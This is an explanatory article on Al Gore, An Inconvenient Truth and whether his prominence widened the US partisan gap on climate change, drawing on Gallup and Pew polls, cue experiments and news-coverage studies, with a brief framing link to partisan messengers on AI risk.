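# Al Gore, An Inconvenient Truth and partisan messengers, from climate change to AI risk

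## Gore, the film and the idea that a messenger can divide the public

Al Gore (born 1948), a Democrat, was US vice president from 1993 to 2001 and lost the 2000 presidential election to the Republican George W. Bush. He then became the best-known American voice on climate change. *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary built around his climate slide show, won two Academy Awards, and Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. Over the same period, American opinion on climate change split by party. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, cite Gallup polls on the share of people who worry "a great deal" about it. The partisan gap, meaning the difference between the Democratic and Republican shares, grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

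Some scholars and commentators connect the two stories, arguing that many Republicans turned against the message because Gore delivered it. That would be a messenger effect, in which people respond differently to the same message because of who delivers it. The question has come up again with AI risk, the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI, up to loss of human control or human extinction. American opinion on AI has begun to differ by party, and the public figures who warn about the risk have political identities too.

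### Gore's career on climate change

As a Harvard student in 1968, Gore heard the oceanographer Roger Revelle lecture on the steady rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The curve shocked him, according to the historian Spencer Weart's online history for the American Institute of Physics. Tennessee voters sent Gore to the House of Representatives in 1976 and to the Senate in 1984. Weart dates the first congressional hearing on climate change to May 1976, before Gore had a seat, though admirers sometimes credit him with it. Gore held his own hearings in 1981, when he and a few colleagues set out to embarrass Ronald Reagan's new administration over its plan to cut carbon dioxide research. The press attention helped stop the worst of the cuts. In Weart's judgment, the fight also cemented a relationship among climate scientists, environmentalists and Democratic politicians, 25 years before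 the film. Gore called the astronomer Carl Sagan to a 1984 hearing because Sagan, unlike the specialists, was famous enough to draw television cameras.

Republicans attacked Gore's environmentalism as soon as Bill Clinton chose him as running mate in 1992. Gore had just published *Earth in the Balance*, which compared civilization to a dysfunctional family and called cars a "mortal threat". Vice President Dan Quayle quoted both passages to an audience in Michigan, the car industry's home state, and called them "pretty bizarre stuff", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Quayle*. President George H. W. Bush called Gore "Ozone Man" on the campaign trail, as Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part III* (2015) recounts. The party was still divided. Bush's own head of the Environmental Protection Agency said on television that he did not consider Gore an extremist, and Bush had signed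 the United Nations climate convention that June. But according to E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*, Republican leaders moved from worry about climate change to doubt during Bush's single term, while Gore was still a senator.

As vice president, Gore pushed for a carbon tax and helped broker the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries such limits, and the Clinton administration never submitted Kyoto for ratification. Conservatives had by then spent years fighting the treaty and attacking the science as well as the cost, according to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber (2017). Gore promised in his 2000 campaign to ratify the treaty.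 That April, National Journal reported that Republican National Committee staff were gleefully faxing out passages from Gore's book *Earth in the Balance*.

After the defeat, Gore went back to a talk he had first given in 1989, with flip charts. By his own estimate, he had given it more than a thousand times by the time the film came out. The producer Laurie David saw a ten-minute version in New York in 2004 and helped assemble a team to film it, with Davis Guggenheim as director. The film cost about $1.5 million, opened in American cinemas in May 2006 and took nearly $50 million worldwide, about half of it in the United States. Guggenheim had persuaded Gore that a film, unlike a live lecture, needed a character for the audience to follow, and that Gore had to be that character. Gore opens with a joke about losing the election: "I used to be the next president of the United States of America."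 The film presents the ice cores and retreating glaciers alongside that loss, his sister's death from lung cancer and his son's near-fatal accident, so viewers could not watch the science without also watching the politician.

In early 2007 the film won the Academy Awards for best documentary and best original song. That October the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *The Nobel Peace Prize for 2007* (2007) named Gore joint winner with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, and described him as "probably the single individual who has done most" to spread understanding of the measures needed. Gore answered that the climate crisis "is not a political issue", but his opponents treated it as one. *How Al Gore Galvanized the Climate Change Movement* (Khan, 2012) quotes Myron Ebell, who directed a center on energy and environment and campaigned against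 climate policy, calling Gore "a wonderful target for our side". Critics also accused Gore of exaggerating. According to the review in ABC News' *Scientists were dead right* (2026), however, most of the film's scientific observations have come true or are on course to, so the case that he did harm cannot rest mainly on his having been wrong.

### Why party cues work, and why some of them repel

Most people have to take somebody's word on climate change. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans what the greenhouse effect was in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, 38 percent thought it was a new advance in agriculture or a new architectural style. Three years later, 54 percent of respondents to another national survey believed that a hole in the atmosphere caused the greenhouse effect. Guber cites both results to explain why voters rely on shortcuts. Learning atmospheric physics takes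 time and effort, and one vote changes almost nothing, so it makes sense to ask what trusted people think. The easiest shortcut is a party cue, a signal, usually carried by the news, of where a party or its leaders stand on an issue.

The standard theory of how this works comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it. People who follow politics are more likely to receive it. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they notice the clash, which takes some background knowledge. Party cues supply that knowledge. When political elites (politicians, party leaders and other prominent figures whose stated positions reach the public) agree on an issue, attentive citizens of both parties move in the same direction, but when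 elites split, attentive citizens split along the same lines. A Republican might accept a lecture on carbon dioxide by an unknown scientist because nothing marks it as Democratic. If Al Gore gave the same lecture, even a voter who barely follows politics could recognize it as Democratic.

Researchers distinguish an in-group cue, which comes from a person's own party, from an out-group cue, which comes from the opposing one. They use "backlash" to mean that people move away from a position because a source they dislike supports it. Zaller's theory can explain a divide without backlash. If Democrats accept Gore's message while Republicans recognize it as Democratic and ignore it, the gap between them widens even though no Republican has changed position. Backlash is a stronger claim that needs its own explanation, and researchers have proposed two.

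One way a messenger can divide the public is by leading voters to draw inferences from little information. A voter who disliked four of a politician's last five proposals, and knows only that he supports the latest one, has good reason to expect to dislike it too. She need not hate him to reach this conclusion, since his record is the only evidence she has. This reasoning works better for policies than for facts, because Gore's support for carbon taxes has no bearing on temperature readings. But a voter might reasonably suspect that a politician who wants more regulation will overstate the problem it is meant to solve.

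The other explanation is that people reject a position because they dislike the politician who holds it. Parties are social groups, and agreeing with a leader of the rival group is uncomfortable in itself, so people adopt an opinion that fits the feeling. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Taylor (2025), in *A Trump effect on immigration policy attitudes?*, applies the idea to presidents, suggesting that people who strongly like or dislike one may come to support or oppose his policies as a result. The same could apply to Gore, since around the time of the film's release 75 percent of Republicans told Gallup that they had an unfavorable view of him.

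The two explanations differ in what should happen when people learn more about a policy. If people are repelled because they infer what the policy is like from the politician's name, a full description should weaken the effect, because the name no longer adds much. If they are repelled because they dislike the politician, the description should help less, and the less popular of two politicians with identical views should repel people more. A campaigner who accepted the first explanation would give people better information, while one who accepted the second would find another speaker.

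Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, tested both kinds of cue during the 2008 presidential campaign. He asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, and on each issue he described a policy that both the Democrat Barack Obama and the Republican John McCain supported. For each issue, he randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read only the description, another also learned that Obama supported the policy, and the third also learned that McCain did. Within each party, he then compared people who had seen a name with those who had not.

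McCain's endorsement did not raise support for a policy among Republicans, and Obama's did not raise it among Democrats. But Democrats became more likely to oppose a policy when they learned that McCain backed it, and Republicans reacted to Obama in the same way. In a further experiment, President George W. Bush's endorsement did not change Republicans' support but reduced Democrats'. In *Polarizing Cues* (2014), a summary for AJPS, the journal that had published the study, Nicholson concluded that a name alone can lead some partisans to oppose a policy they would otherwise support.

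He also compared the leaders' names with plain party labels, and found that only the names pushed people in the other party away from a policy. This suggests that dislike of the leader is the more likely explanation, since a Republican can infer much the same things about a policy's likely content from "Democrats support this" as from "Obama supports this." The evidence isn't conclusive, because a leader's name may also convey more information than a party label.

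Nicholson's experiment differs considerably from Gore's case. It measured support for policies, while much of the argument about Gore concerns belief in facts. Obama and McCain were nominees at the height of a campaign, whereas Gore in 2006 held no office and was not running for one. Participants also gave their opinions immediately after reading about an endorsement, with no rival messages and no time to forget. Rasmus Skytte studied the cues that appear in ordinary reporting, and most people barely changed their policy views in response, according to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of his 2025 article. Nicholson's result therefore makes backlash against Gore plausible but does not show how big it was.

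### Three different claims about Gore

People who argue about Gore's influence tend to conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the film changed its viewers, that Gore's prominence pushed Republicans away, and that he caused the partisan divide.

To show that the film changed its viewers' beliefs, a researcher would need to measure those beliefs before and after the screening, and compare any change with the change over the same weeks among similar people who didn't see it. Ideally, the researcher would randomly assign people to watch the film or not. Otherwise self-selection will make the film look more persuasive than it was, because people who already agree with a message are more likely to choose to see it. Even a well-designed study of viewers would reveal little about whether the film divided the public, because a film can persuade everyone who sees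 it and still widen the partisan gap if most of them are Democrats.

The claim that Gore pushed Republicans away is mostly about people who never saw the film. Stecula and Merkley make it in *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, published in The Conversation, where they call the film a possible "catalyst" of polarization. Gore featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, and they argue that Republicans saw him as just a Democratic politician they disliked. Evidence for the claim would have to show that Republicans encountered Gore, that they became more skeptical afterwards, and that the speaker mattered apart from the speech. A partisan gap that grew because Democrats became more worried would not count. The cleanest way to isolate the speaker's effect is to have different people deliver the same words. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) did this for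 immigration in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, where participants heard speeches by Presidents Obama and Trump or the same speeches read by an actor.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion at Yale University, said in 2014 that for every person the film engaged, at least as many "were turned off because they disliked Al Gore long before" it appeared. Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger quote the remark in the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) to support their view that the film fed polarization. But Leiserowitz went on to say that such people disregard Gore's message, which may leave their skepticism unchanged rather than increase it.

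The boldest claim is in Preposterous Universe's *Is Al Gore Responsible for Destroying the Planet?* (2010), where the physicist Sean Carroll wrote of American conservatives' hostility to climate science, "I have a theory: it's Al Gore's fault," and credited the idea to the filmmaker and former marine biologist Randy Olson. Few writers go that far. A New Scientist article on Gore's 2017 sequel said it would be "going too far" to say that his association with the issue caused the split, and used the term "lightning rod" instead. At the other extreme, the sociologists Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright said during the 2014 quarrel that no reputable researcher would claim that Gore had contributed to partisanship on climate at all. That seems too strong, given that Leiserowitz had just said something close to it, though "contributed" is a weak word that would be true even if Gore had added only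 half a point to the gap.

How much smaller the partisan gap would have been without Gore as the public face of the issue depends on who would have replaced him. The conservative blog Power Line proposed McCain, who had already sponsored emissions-trading bills with Democratic senators. If people had responded to him as they did in Nicholson's experiment, Republicans would have lost a reason to recoil without gaining a reason to agree. The gap would still have narrowed, partly because some Democrats would have become less supportive. If another prominent Democrat had replaced Gore, Republicans would still have been hearing from the opposing party, so Gore's personal share of the gap would be only the extra dislike he attracted. With no celebrity at all, the issue would probably have received less news coverage and public attention, and perhaps there would have been less concern in both parties.

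Researchers cannot observe how public opinion would have developed with a different spokesperson, but they can check whether Republican opinion turned when coverage of Gore surged, and they can run experiments that attribute the same message to different people. They also have to separate Gore's effect from changes that would have happened with any spokesperson, including any caused by a conservative campaign against climate policy that was well under way before he made the film.

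## How the partisan gap on climate change moved before and after 2006

If Gore drove Republicans away from concern about climate change, their opinions should have shifted after he became the issue's public face. Two polling organizations, Gallup and the Pew Research Center, have asked Americans the same questions often enough to check. Gallup, which has the longer record, asked about global warming in November 1997, during the argument over the Kyoto Protocol, and has asked again almost every March since 2001. One of these polls came two months before the film opened in cinemas, and the next came a few weeks after its Academy Awards.

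*A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) went back further, to Gallup's 1990 poll, in which Democrats and Republicans worried almost equally about global warming, as they did about air pollution, toxic waste and the loss of rainforests. By 2000 Republicans had begun to worry less than Democrats, so the divide opened at least six years before the film. This counts against the idea that the film started the divide, but Gore himself could still have started it, since he was vice president for most of the 1990s.

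### One question from 1997 to 2026

Gallup asks people for their "view of when the effects of global warming will begin to happen". They can answer that the effects "have already begun to happen", will start within a few years, will start within their lifetime, will come later and affect future generations, or will never happen. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, calculated the shares for each party from Gallup's data, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

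Percentage answering that the effects have already begun, from Dunlap and colleagues:

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| March 2001 | 61 | 49 | 12 |
| March 2003 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| March 2005 | 64 | 41 | 23 |
| March 2006 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| March 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| March 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| March 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| March 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
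| March 2013 | 68 | 37 | 31 |
| March 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |

From 1997 to 2005 the gap grew by 19 points. Democrats rose 12 points and Republicans fell 7, so Democrats accounted for nearly two thirds of the growth. From 2005 to 2008 Democrats rose another 12 points and Republicans rose 1, so the gap grew by 11 points, all from the Democratic side. From 2008 to 2010 both parties became more skeptical, but Democrats fell 6 points and Republicans fell 13, so the gap grew by another 7 points, all from the Republican side.

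Measured this way, Republicans moved toward doubt before the film and again after 2008, but hardly at all across the three years that include Gore's greatest fame. The yearly figures give more reason to think he widened the gap. It barely changed from March 2006 to March 2007, while the film was in cinemas and winning its Oscars. But it grew by 10 points over the next twelve months, which included his Nobel Peace Prize, as the Democratic share rose 6 points and the Republican share fell 4.

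That jump is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Each poll reached about 1,000 adults, of whom perhaps 450 were Republicans or leaned Republican, and chance can shift the share in a group that size by almost 5 points either way. The change in the gap depends on four such groups, two in each year, so chance could move it by about 9 points.

The gap narrowed for a while after 2010 and then reached new highs. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, reported in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 82 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans said the effects of climate change had begun. Independents were much closer to Democrats, at 66 percent. A larger share of Republicans, 36 percent, said the effects would never happen.

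Those figures do not extend the table, because they leave leaning independents out of the parties. They can be compared with those in Dunlap's 2008 article, which also kept independents separate. *Climate-Change Views* gave 46 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans for 1997, and 76 and 41 percent for 2008. The gap between the parties therefore grew from one point to 35 in eleven years, and to 54 eighteen years later. A decline among Republicans accounts for 13 of the 19 points added since 2008.

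Other survey questions now show a similar partisan gap. In 2001, 52 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. In 2026 the shares were 28 and 90 percent. Only 6 percent of Republicans now worry "a great deal" about warming, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded. Pew words its question about causes differently and groups independents who lean toward a party with that party, but its March 2026 survey also found a wide gap. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), a summary by the National Center for Science Education, reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans blamed human activity, a difference of 54 points.

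### Whether the gap grew faster after the film

Gallup has asked five more questions often enough to compare the years around the film. It asks how much people "personally worry" about global warming, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and whether "increases in the Earth's temperature over the last century are due more to" pollution from human activities or to natural changes. It also asks whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of the problem, whether most scientists believe that warming is occurring, and whether warming will be "a serious threat to you or your way of life" in the respondent's lifetime.

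Partisan gap in points, each March, calculated from the party shares in Dunlap and colleagues:

| Answer | 2001 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 12 | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Human activities are the main cause | 17 | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| News generally exaggerates the problem | 21 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| Most scientists believe it is occurring | 10 | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Serious threat in own lifetime | 13 | 22 | 23 | 32 |
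| Worry a great deal | 22 | 32 | 29 | 34 |
| Average of the six | 16 | 27 | 30 | 37 |

(Republicans are the higher group on exaggeration and Democrats on everything else.)

The average gap grew by about 2.2 points a year in the five years before the film opened, 1.6 points a year over the next two, and 3.3 points a year from 2008 to 2010. It was therefore already widening before the film opened, and it did not widen faster in the two years afterwards. The growth sped up after 2008, during the years when the country went through a recession and the Republican Party turned more sharply against climate policy.

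The answers about worry are especially hard to reconcile with a Republican backlash. The share of Republicans who worried a great deal rose from 15 percent in 2004 to 19 percent in 2006, and then to 24 percent in March 2007, just after the Oscars, the highest figure for Republicans in any Gallup poll from 2001 to 2016. The share of Democrats rose much more, from 35 to 58 percent, so the gap grew while both parties became more worried. Democrats had already gained 16 of those 23 points by March 2006.

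The film may have contributed even to that early rise, since it premiered at a festival in January 2006. For this reason, Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) took March 2005 as its starting point. Over the next two years, the share of Americans who felt they understood the issue rose from 70 to 76 percent, and the share who thought the effects had begun rose from 54 to 59 percent. Opinion on whether people were causing the warming hardly changed. But Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, within the same two years, and Gallup's figures cannot separate the storm's effect from the film's.

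In the Breakthrough Institute article, which argues that the film fed polarization, Nordhaus and Shellenberger drew a different conclusion from Gallup's question about worry. They combined people who worried "a great deal" with those who worried "a fair amount", and by that measure the partisan gap rose from 24 points in 2006 to 35 in 2008. The gap in the share who worried a great deal fell from 32 to 29. Both results can be right, for example if some mildly worried Republicans stopped worrying while the few who were very worried remained so. Still, a conclusion about the film's effect on the country should not depend on whether "a fair amount" counts as worry.

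Pew's polls give the skeptics of Gore a better case. In June 2006, a few weeks after the film opened, 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said there was "solid evidence that the average temperature on earth has been getting warmer" in recent decades, according to Pew Research Center's *Little Consensus on Global Warming*. By January 2007 both figures had risen, to 86 and 62 percent. Pew Research Center's *A Deeper Partisan Divide over Global Warming* (2008) reports that by April 2008 the Republican figure had fallen 13 points to 49 percent, while the Democratic figure had slipped 2 points to 84 percent. The share of Republicans who wanted the president and Congress to treat global warming as a top priority also dropped, from 23 percent in January 2007 to 12 percent a year later.

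A 13-point fall is too large to be chance, and it fits Gallup's 2007 to 2008 jump. It also came before Obama's election, so his presidency cannot explain it. This is the best evidence in the polls that Republican belief fell while Gore was prominent. But the same fifteen months included the start of a presidential campaign and a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which called warming "unequivocal". Polls taken before and after cannot identify whether Republicans were reacting to Gore, the report or the campaign. A delayed response to Gore is possible, but it would have to be to his continuing presence in the news, since Republican belief had held steady or risen during the film's first months.

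Guber offers a reason to doubt that the decline in concern was about Gore. Between 1989 and 2010, average worry about global warming rose and fell closely with average worry about air pollution and about polluted rivers and lakes. She takes this as a sign of a common cause rather than one specific to climate, such as a backlash against Gore. But averages for the whole public can hide Republicans and Democrats moving in opposite directions. Party did come to matter more for environmental worry in general. On Guber's 0-to-18 scale of worry about six environmental problems, the predicted difference between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat of the same age, education, income, race and gender was about 1 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Global warming divided the parties more than the other five problems did, so something specific to climate may have added to this general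 split over the environment.

### The widest gap, among educated and attentive people

The most careful statistical study of the period is *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), by the sociologists McCright and Dunlap. They combined ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 to test whether party itself had come to matter more, or whether the two parties had come to contain different kinds of people. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of a given answer when the others stay the same. Their models included ideology, education, age, gender, race, income and religious attendance, along with a term that multiplied party by year. If that term is positive, the difference between the parties grew over time.

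It was positive and statistically significant on all four questions, which covered the timing and cause of warming, worry and personal threat. The coefficients imply that a Democrat's odds of saying the effects had already begun were about 1.2 times those of a Republican with the same ideology and background in 2001, and about 4.6 times in 2010.

The model assumes that the effect of party affiliation grew at a constant rate, so it cannot show whether the film changed the pace. In a note, McCright and Dunlap write that polarization accelerated in 2009 and 2010. They were answering a reviewer who had asked whether moderates leaving the Republican Party could explain the trend. Between 2003 and 2010, people who called themselves Republicans became more conservative, older and richer, but the changes were small and the models already accounted for them.

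The same study found the widest gaps among people who had more education or thought they knew more. Among those who said they understood global warming very well, 79 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans believed its effects had begun, a gap of 42 points, compared with 18 points among everyone else. In the 2001 to 2008 polls, Dunlap and colleagues found a partisan gap of 15 points among people without a college degree and 30 points among those with one. In Pew Research Center's April 2008 poll, Democratic graduates were more likely than other Democrats to say that people were causing the warming (75 versus 52 percent), but Republican graduates were less likely than other Republicans to say so (19 versus 31 percent).

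Zaller's theory predicts this pattern, because people who follow politics closely are the ones who know where their party stands. The pattern fits less well with the hope that audiences would come to agree about climate change once they knew more about it. But it is little evidence of Gore's own effect. An attentive Republican would have heard Gore, and would also have heard Senator James Inhofe and the radio host Rush Limbaugh attacking climate science. Polls would look the same whether Republicans were reacting against Gore or following Inhofe. The pattern also appeared in the early 2000s, before the film. It doesn't always hold, since a study of the 1997 Kyoto debate found more division by party among people who said they knew little. Guber found it "tempting to suggest" that activists such as Gore had "emboldened the opposition", but her data contain no measure of who had heard him or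 what they thought of him.

### What each party thought of Gore

Republicans could recoil from Gore as a messenger only if they disliked him, and they already disliked him well before the film. In late June 2006, Gallup (2006) found that 19 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats had a favorable opinion of him. Among all Americans the figure was 48 percent, about where it had been since 2002 and below his 1992–2001 average of 56 percent. A year later he was still one of the country's more divisive politicians, with a net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable ratings) of −58 among Republicans and +56 among Democrats (Gallup 2007). Of the eight politicians Gallup listed, only Hillary Clinton did worse with Republicans, at −71, while Obama was at −25.

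Republicans then warmed to Gore a little. After the Nobel announcement in October 2007, 32 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats viewed him favorably, according to Gallup's *VP Favorable Ratings* (2010). In April 2008, 29 percent of Republicans viewed him favorably and 62 percent unfavorably, slightly better for Gore than in 2002, according to Pew Research Center's *Opinion of Oprah More Politicized, Gore's Ratings Improve* (2008). Pew recorded the Republican retreat on climate during these same months, so increasing dislike of Gore cannot explain it. A constant dislike could still have done more damage than before if Republicans were hearing from him far more often.

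By July 2010 Gore's favorable rating had halved among Republicans, to 16 percent, and fallen among Democrats, to 72 percent. The share of Republicans who believed warming had begun was also near its lowest point. The two Republican declines look connected, but bad publicity about Gore's private life may also have hurt his rating, as Gallup took the poll shortly after he and his wife announced their separation. Doubts about warming could also have lowered Gore's rating, since Republicans who had decided for other reasons that global warming was exaggerated would have had a new reason to dislike the man best known for warning about it.

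## How Gore came to dominate news about climate change

Republicans disliked Gore about as much in 2008 as in 2002. If he put more of them off climate change after the film than before it, this was most likely because they saw or heard about him more often. Nearly all of that exposure came through the news, so researchers can estimate it by counting news stories.

Merkley and Stecula, the political scientists who called the film a possible catalyst of polarization, examined climate coverage going back to the 1980s. They looked at high-circulation newspapers, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today, at the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC, and at the cable channel Fox News. Many scholars blamed Republican climate skepticism on industry groups and think tanks that had misled people through the press, and Merkley and Stecula wanted to know whose messages had actually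 reached the public. Their article appeared in 2018 as *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*

### Whose messages reached the public

In their later essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula report that people and groups who denied climate science appeared in at most a quarter of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups became more common in the news, but only 16 percent of their messages denied the science, and most of those appeared around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Politicians' share of climate coverage rose from about a quarter in the Kyoto years to more than half in 2014.

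Democratic politicians appeared often in the news and agreed with each other. From the 1990s on, between 90 and 100 percent of their messages endorsed the scientific consensus or the need for policies to limit climate change. Republican messages were fewer and more mixed. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20 percent of them cast doubt on the science. Republicans turned more hostile under Obama, and in his second term over 40 percent of their messages were "anti-climate". Republican voters were getting a clear message from Democrats and a mixed one from their own party, and Merkley and Stecula infer that these voters probably reacted against the Democrats.

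The percentages are weaker evidence for that inference than they seem, because the Bush-era figure covers only doubts about the science, while the Obama-era figure also includes opposition to climate policy. The shift may therefore look larger than it was. A Republican senator who said that limits on emissions would destroy jobs was not denying the science, although voters would still have easily understood which side he was on.

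The figures for Gore himself come from Merkley and Stecula's 2017 article in The Conversation.

Percentage of climate change stories featuring each, from The Conversation:

| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Gore, on Fox News | 48 | 57 |
| Gore, on network television | 16 | 23 |
| Gore, in the largest newspapers | 13 | 17 |
| The film, on Fox News | 28 | 17 |
| Senator James Inhofe, on Fox News | 0 | 1 |

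Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired the Senate's environment committee until early 2007 and called global warming a hoax. He was the obvious politician for a conservative channel to put on the air. But Fox hardly ever mentioned him in its climate stories, while Gore appeared in about half of them. Publicity for the film can't fully explain this, because the share of stories mentioning the film fell in 2007 while Gore's share rose. At least 40 percent of Fox's climate stories that year featured Gore without mentioning the film.

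If stories had reached viewers at random, someone who saw three of Fox's climate stories in 2007 would have had a 92 percent chance of coming across Gore in at least one. A network viewer would have needed to see about ten stories for the same chance.

A share of stories doesn't show how many stories ran, though, and Fox ran few in 2006. In *Stories of Climate Change*, Mayer (2012) searched transcripts from ABC, CNN, MSNBC and Fox for 2001 to 2010. ABC ran nearly three times as many climate stories in 2006 as in 2005. Fox largely ignored the excitement over the film, and its total barely changed in 2006 before jumping in 2007. For regular Fox viewers, then, Gore became hard to avoid in climate coverage during 2007, some months after the film had left cinemas.

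### Why reporters kept returning to him

Gore's rise in the news was partly an example of a broader trend toward covering politicians. They appeared in about a third of all American news stories by the late 1970s and in two thirds by 2016, according to the Breakthrough Institute essay. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020) reports that the communication researcher Sedona Chinn and colleagues found the same change in about 62,000 climate articles from 11 newspapers. The articles mentioned scientists more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but politicians more often in the 2000s.

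Gore may have dominated climate news partly because political reporters were writing it. Science reporters tend to defer to experts, while political reporters look for opposing sides, and editors regard conflict as news. Gore suited political reporters especially well because he might run for president again. Mayer recounts that when the film won its Oscar in February 2007, ABC reported the award briefly and moved on to whether Gore would enter the 2008 race. CNN's commentators spent much of the following day on the same question. The New York Times gave the award a few sentences in an arts article, while its front section ran a piece about polar research by the paper's climate reporter.

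The film's success also kept putting Gore in the news. Audiences at the Sundance festival gave it three standing ovations in January 2006, according to Khan. Gore was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize at the start of February 2007, the film won an Oscar at the end of that month, and he won the Nobel in October. The UN climate panel shared the nomination and released its major report the day after it was announced. But ABC introduced that report as the work of 600 authors and 600 reviewers, and most viewers couldn't have named any of them. Gore was already famous, and both ABC and CNN reported his Nobel as a story of defeat and comeback.

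### Why opponents wanted him there too

The people campaigning against climate policy were happy to see Gore as its public face. Upin and Hockenberry (2012) interviewed several of them for *Climate of Doubt*, a documentary for the American public broadcaster PBS. James Taylor of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that hosts conferences for climate skeptics, called Gore "probably the best thing that could happen to global warming skeptics." Myron Ebell, who had called Gore a wonderful target, explained that Gore was "very politically divisive and controversial". Tim Phillips, president of the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, thought the trouble was Gore's manner, which struck people as "holier than thou".

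These men were speaking in 2012, after climate legislation had died in the Senate, and people who have won tend to remember their success as planned. A strategy document that Ebell helped write in 1998 defined victory as getting the public to recognize "uncertainties in climate science", a goal that didn't require making anyone a villain. Taylor also recalled that before the 2008 election many people had told his side to tone down its message on global warming, because the public had already made up its mind against them. Attacking Gore looks more like an opportunity his opponents took when they thought they were losing than the center of a long campaign.

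On February 18, 2007, a week before the Oscars, the Fox host Sean Hannity broadcast a special report on Gore's travel by private jet. Hannity said that a private flight did more than four times the carbon damage of a commercial one, and suggested replacing the phrase "limousine liberals" with "Gulfstream liberals".

The day after the ceremony, the Tennessee Center for Policy Research, a small free-market think tank in Nashville, published Gore's utility bills. Its report, *Al Gore's Personal Energy Use Is His Own "Inconvenient Truth"* (2007), said that Gore's house had used nearly 221,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2006, more than 20 times the average American household's 10,656. With gas, the year's bills came to nearly $30,000. Gore's spokeswoman did not dispute the figures, according to ABC News' *Al Gore's 'Inconvenient Truth'?* (2007). She said that both Gores worked from home,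 bought renewable electricity through a local program, were installing solar panels, and paid for offsets to cancel the rest of their emissions. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim a "mixture".

The numbers were broadly right, but they had nothing to do with whether the planet was warming. Drew Johnson, the think tank's 27-year-old president, said he would not have cared about anyone else's bill, but Gore "tells other people how to live". This line of attack needs an individual target, so critics could not have used it against the UN climate panel. It also lasts, because people can follow it without knowing any science. Hannity put the figures to a guest the night they were released, and the Washington Times was still citing the 20 rooms and the $30,000 in October, in an editorial about the Nobel Prize.

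Critics also used Gore to change the subject. Five days after the UN panel's report came out, Fox interviewed Chris Horner, who worked with Ebell at the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Horner turned from the report to Gore, saying "this is Gore being Gore, a member of the intolerant left". Gore had not written the report, but even viewers who knew nothing about the panel already had opinions about him.

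### Gore speaking and others speaking about Gore

Hannity's report on the jet and a clip of Gore explaining the ice cores both count as stories that feature Gore. A Fox viewer was therefore exposed to Gore but may have heard little of his message. The article in The Conversation does not make this distinction when it concludes that anyone who followed climate news in those years was "exposed to Al Gore and his message".

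Mayer, a public policy scholar at Duke University, gives the best picture of what that viewer heard. He sorted stories by plot, searching for global warming close to words such as "drought" or "glacier" for a "climate tragedy" story, and close to words such as "fraud", "alarmist" or "hysteria" for a "hoax" story. The hoax stories typically cast scientists as frauds, sometimes with Gore as their promoter. Searches like these misfile some stories, but when Mayer checked for errors, he found that a Fox story filed under "hoax" was more likely to belong there than one from another network.

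Up to 2006, Fox ran more climate tragedy stories than hoax stories. In 2007 it ran more than five times as many hoax stories as the year before, and they outnumbered the tragedy stories by 1.3 to 1. Mayer read the coverage from February 2007 closely and found that ABC presented Gore and the scientists as heroes, while Fox increasingly presented Gore as the main villain. Mayer quotes no Fox interview with him from that month. The guest who defended him on Fox after the Oscars was the actress Daryl Hannah. CNN, by contrast, broadcast a long interview with Gore when he won the Nobel.

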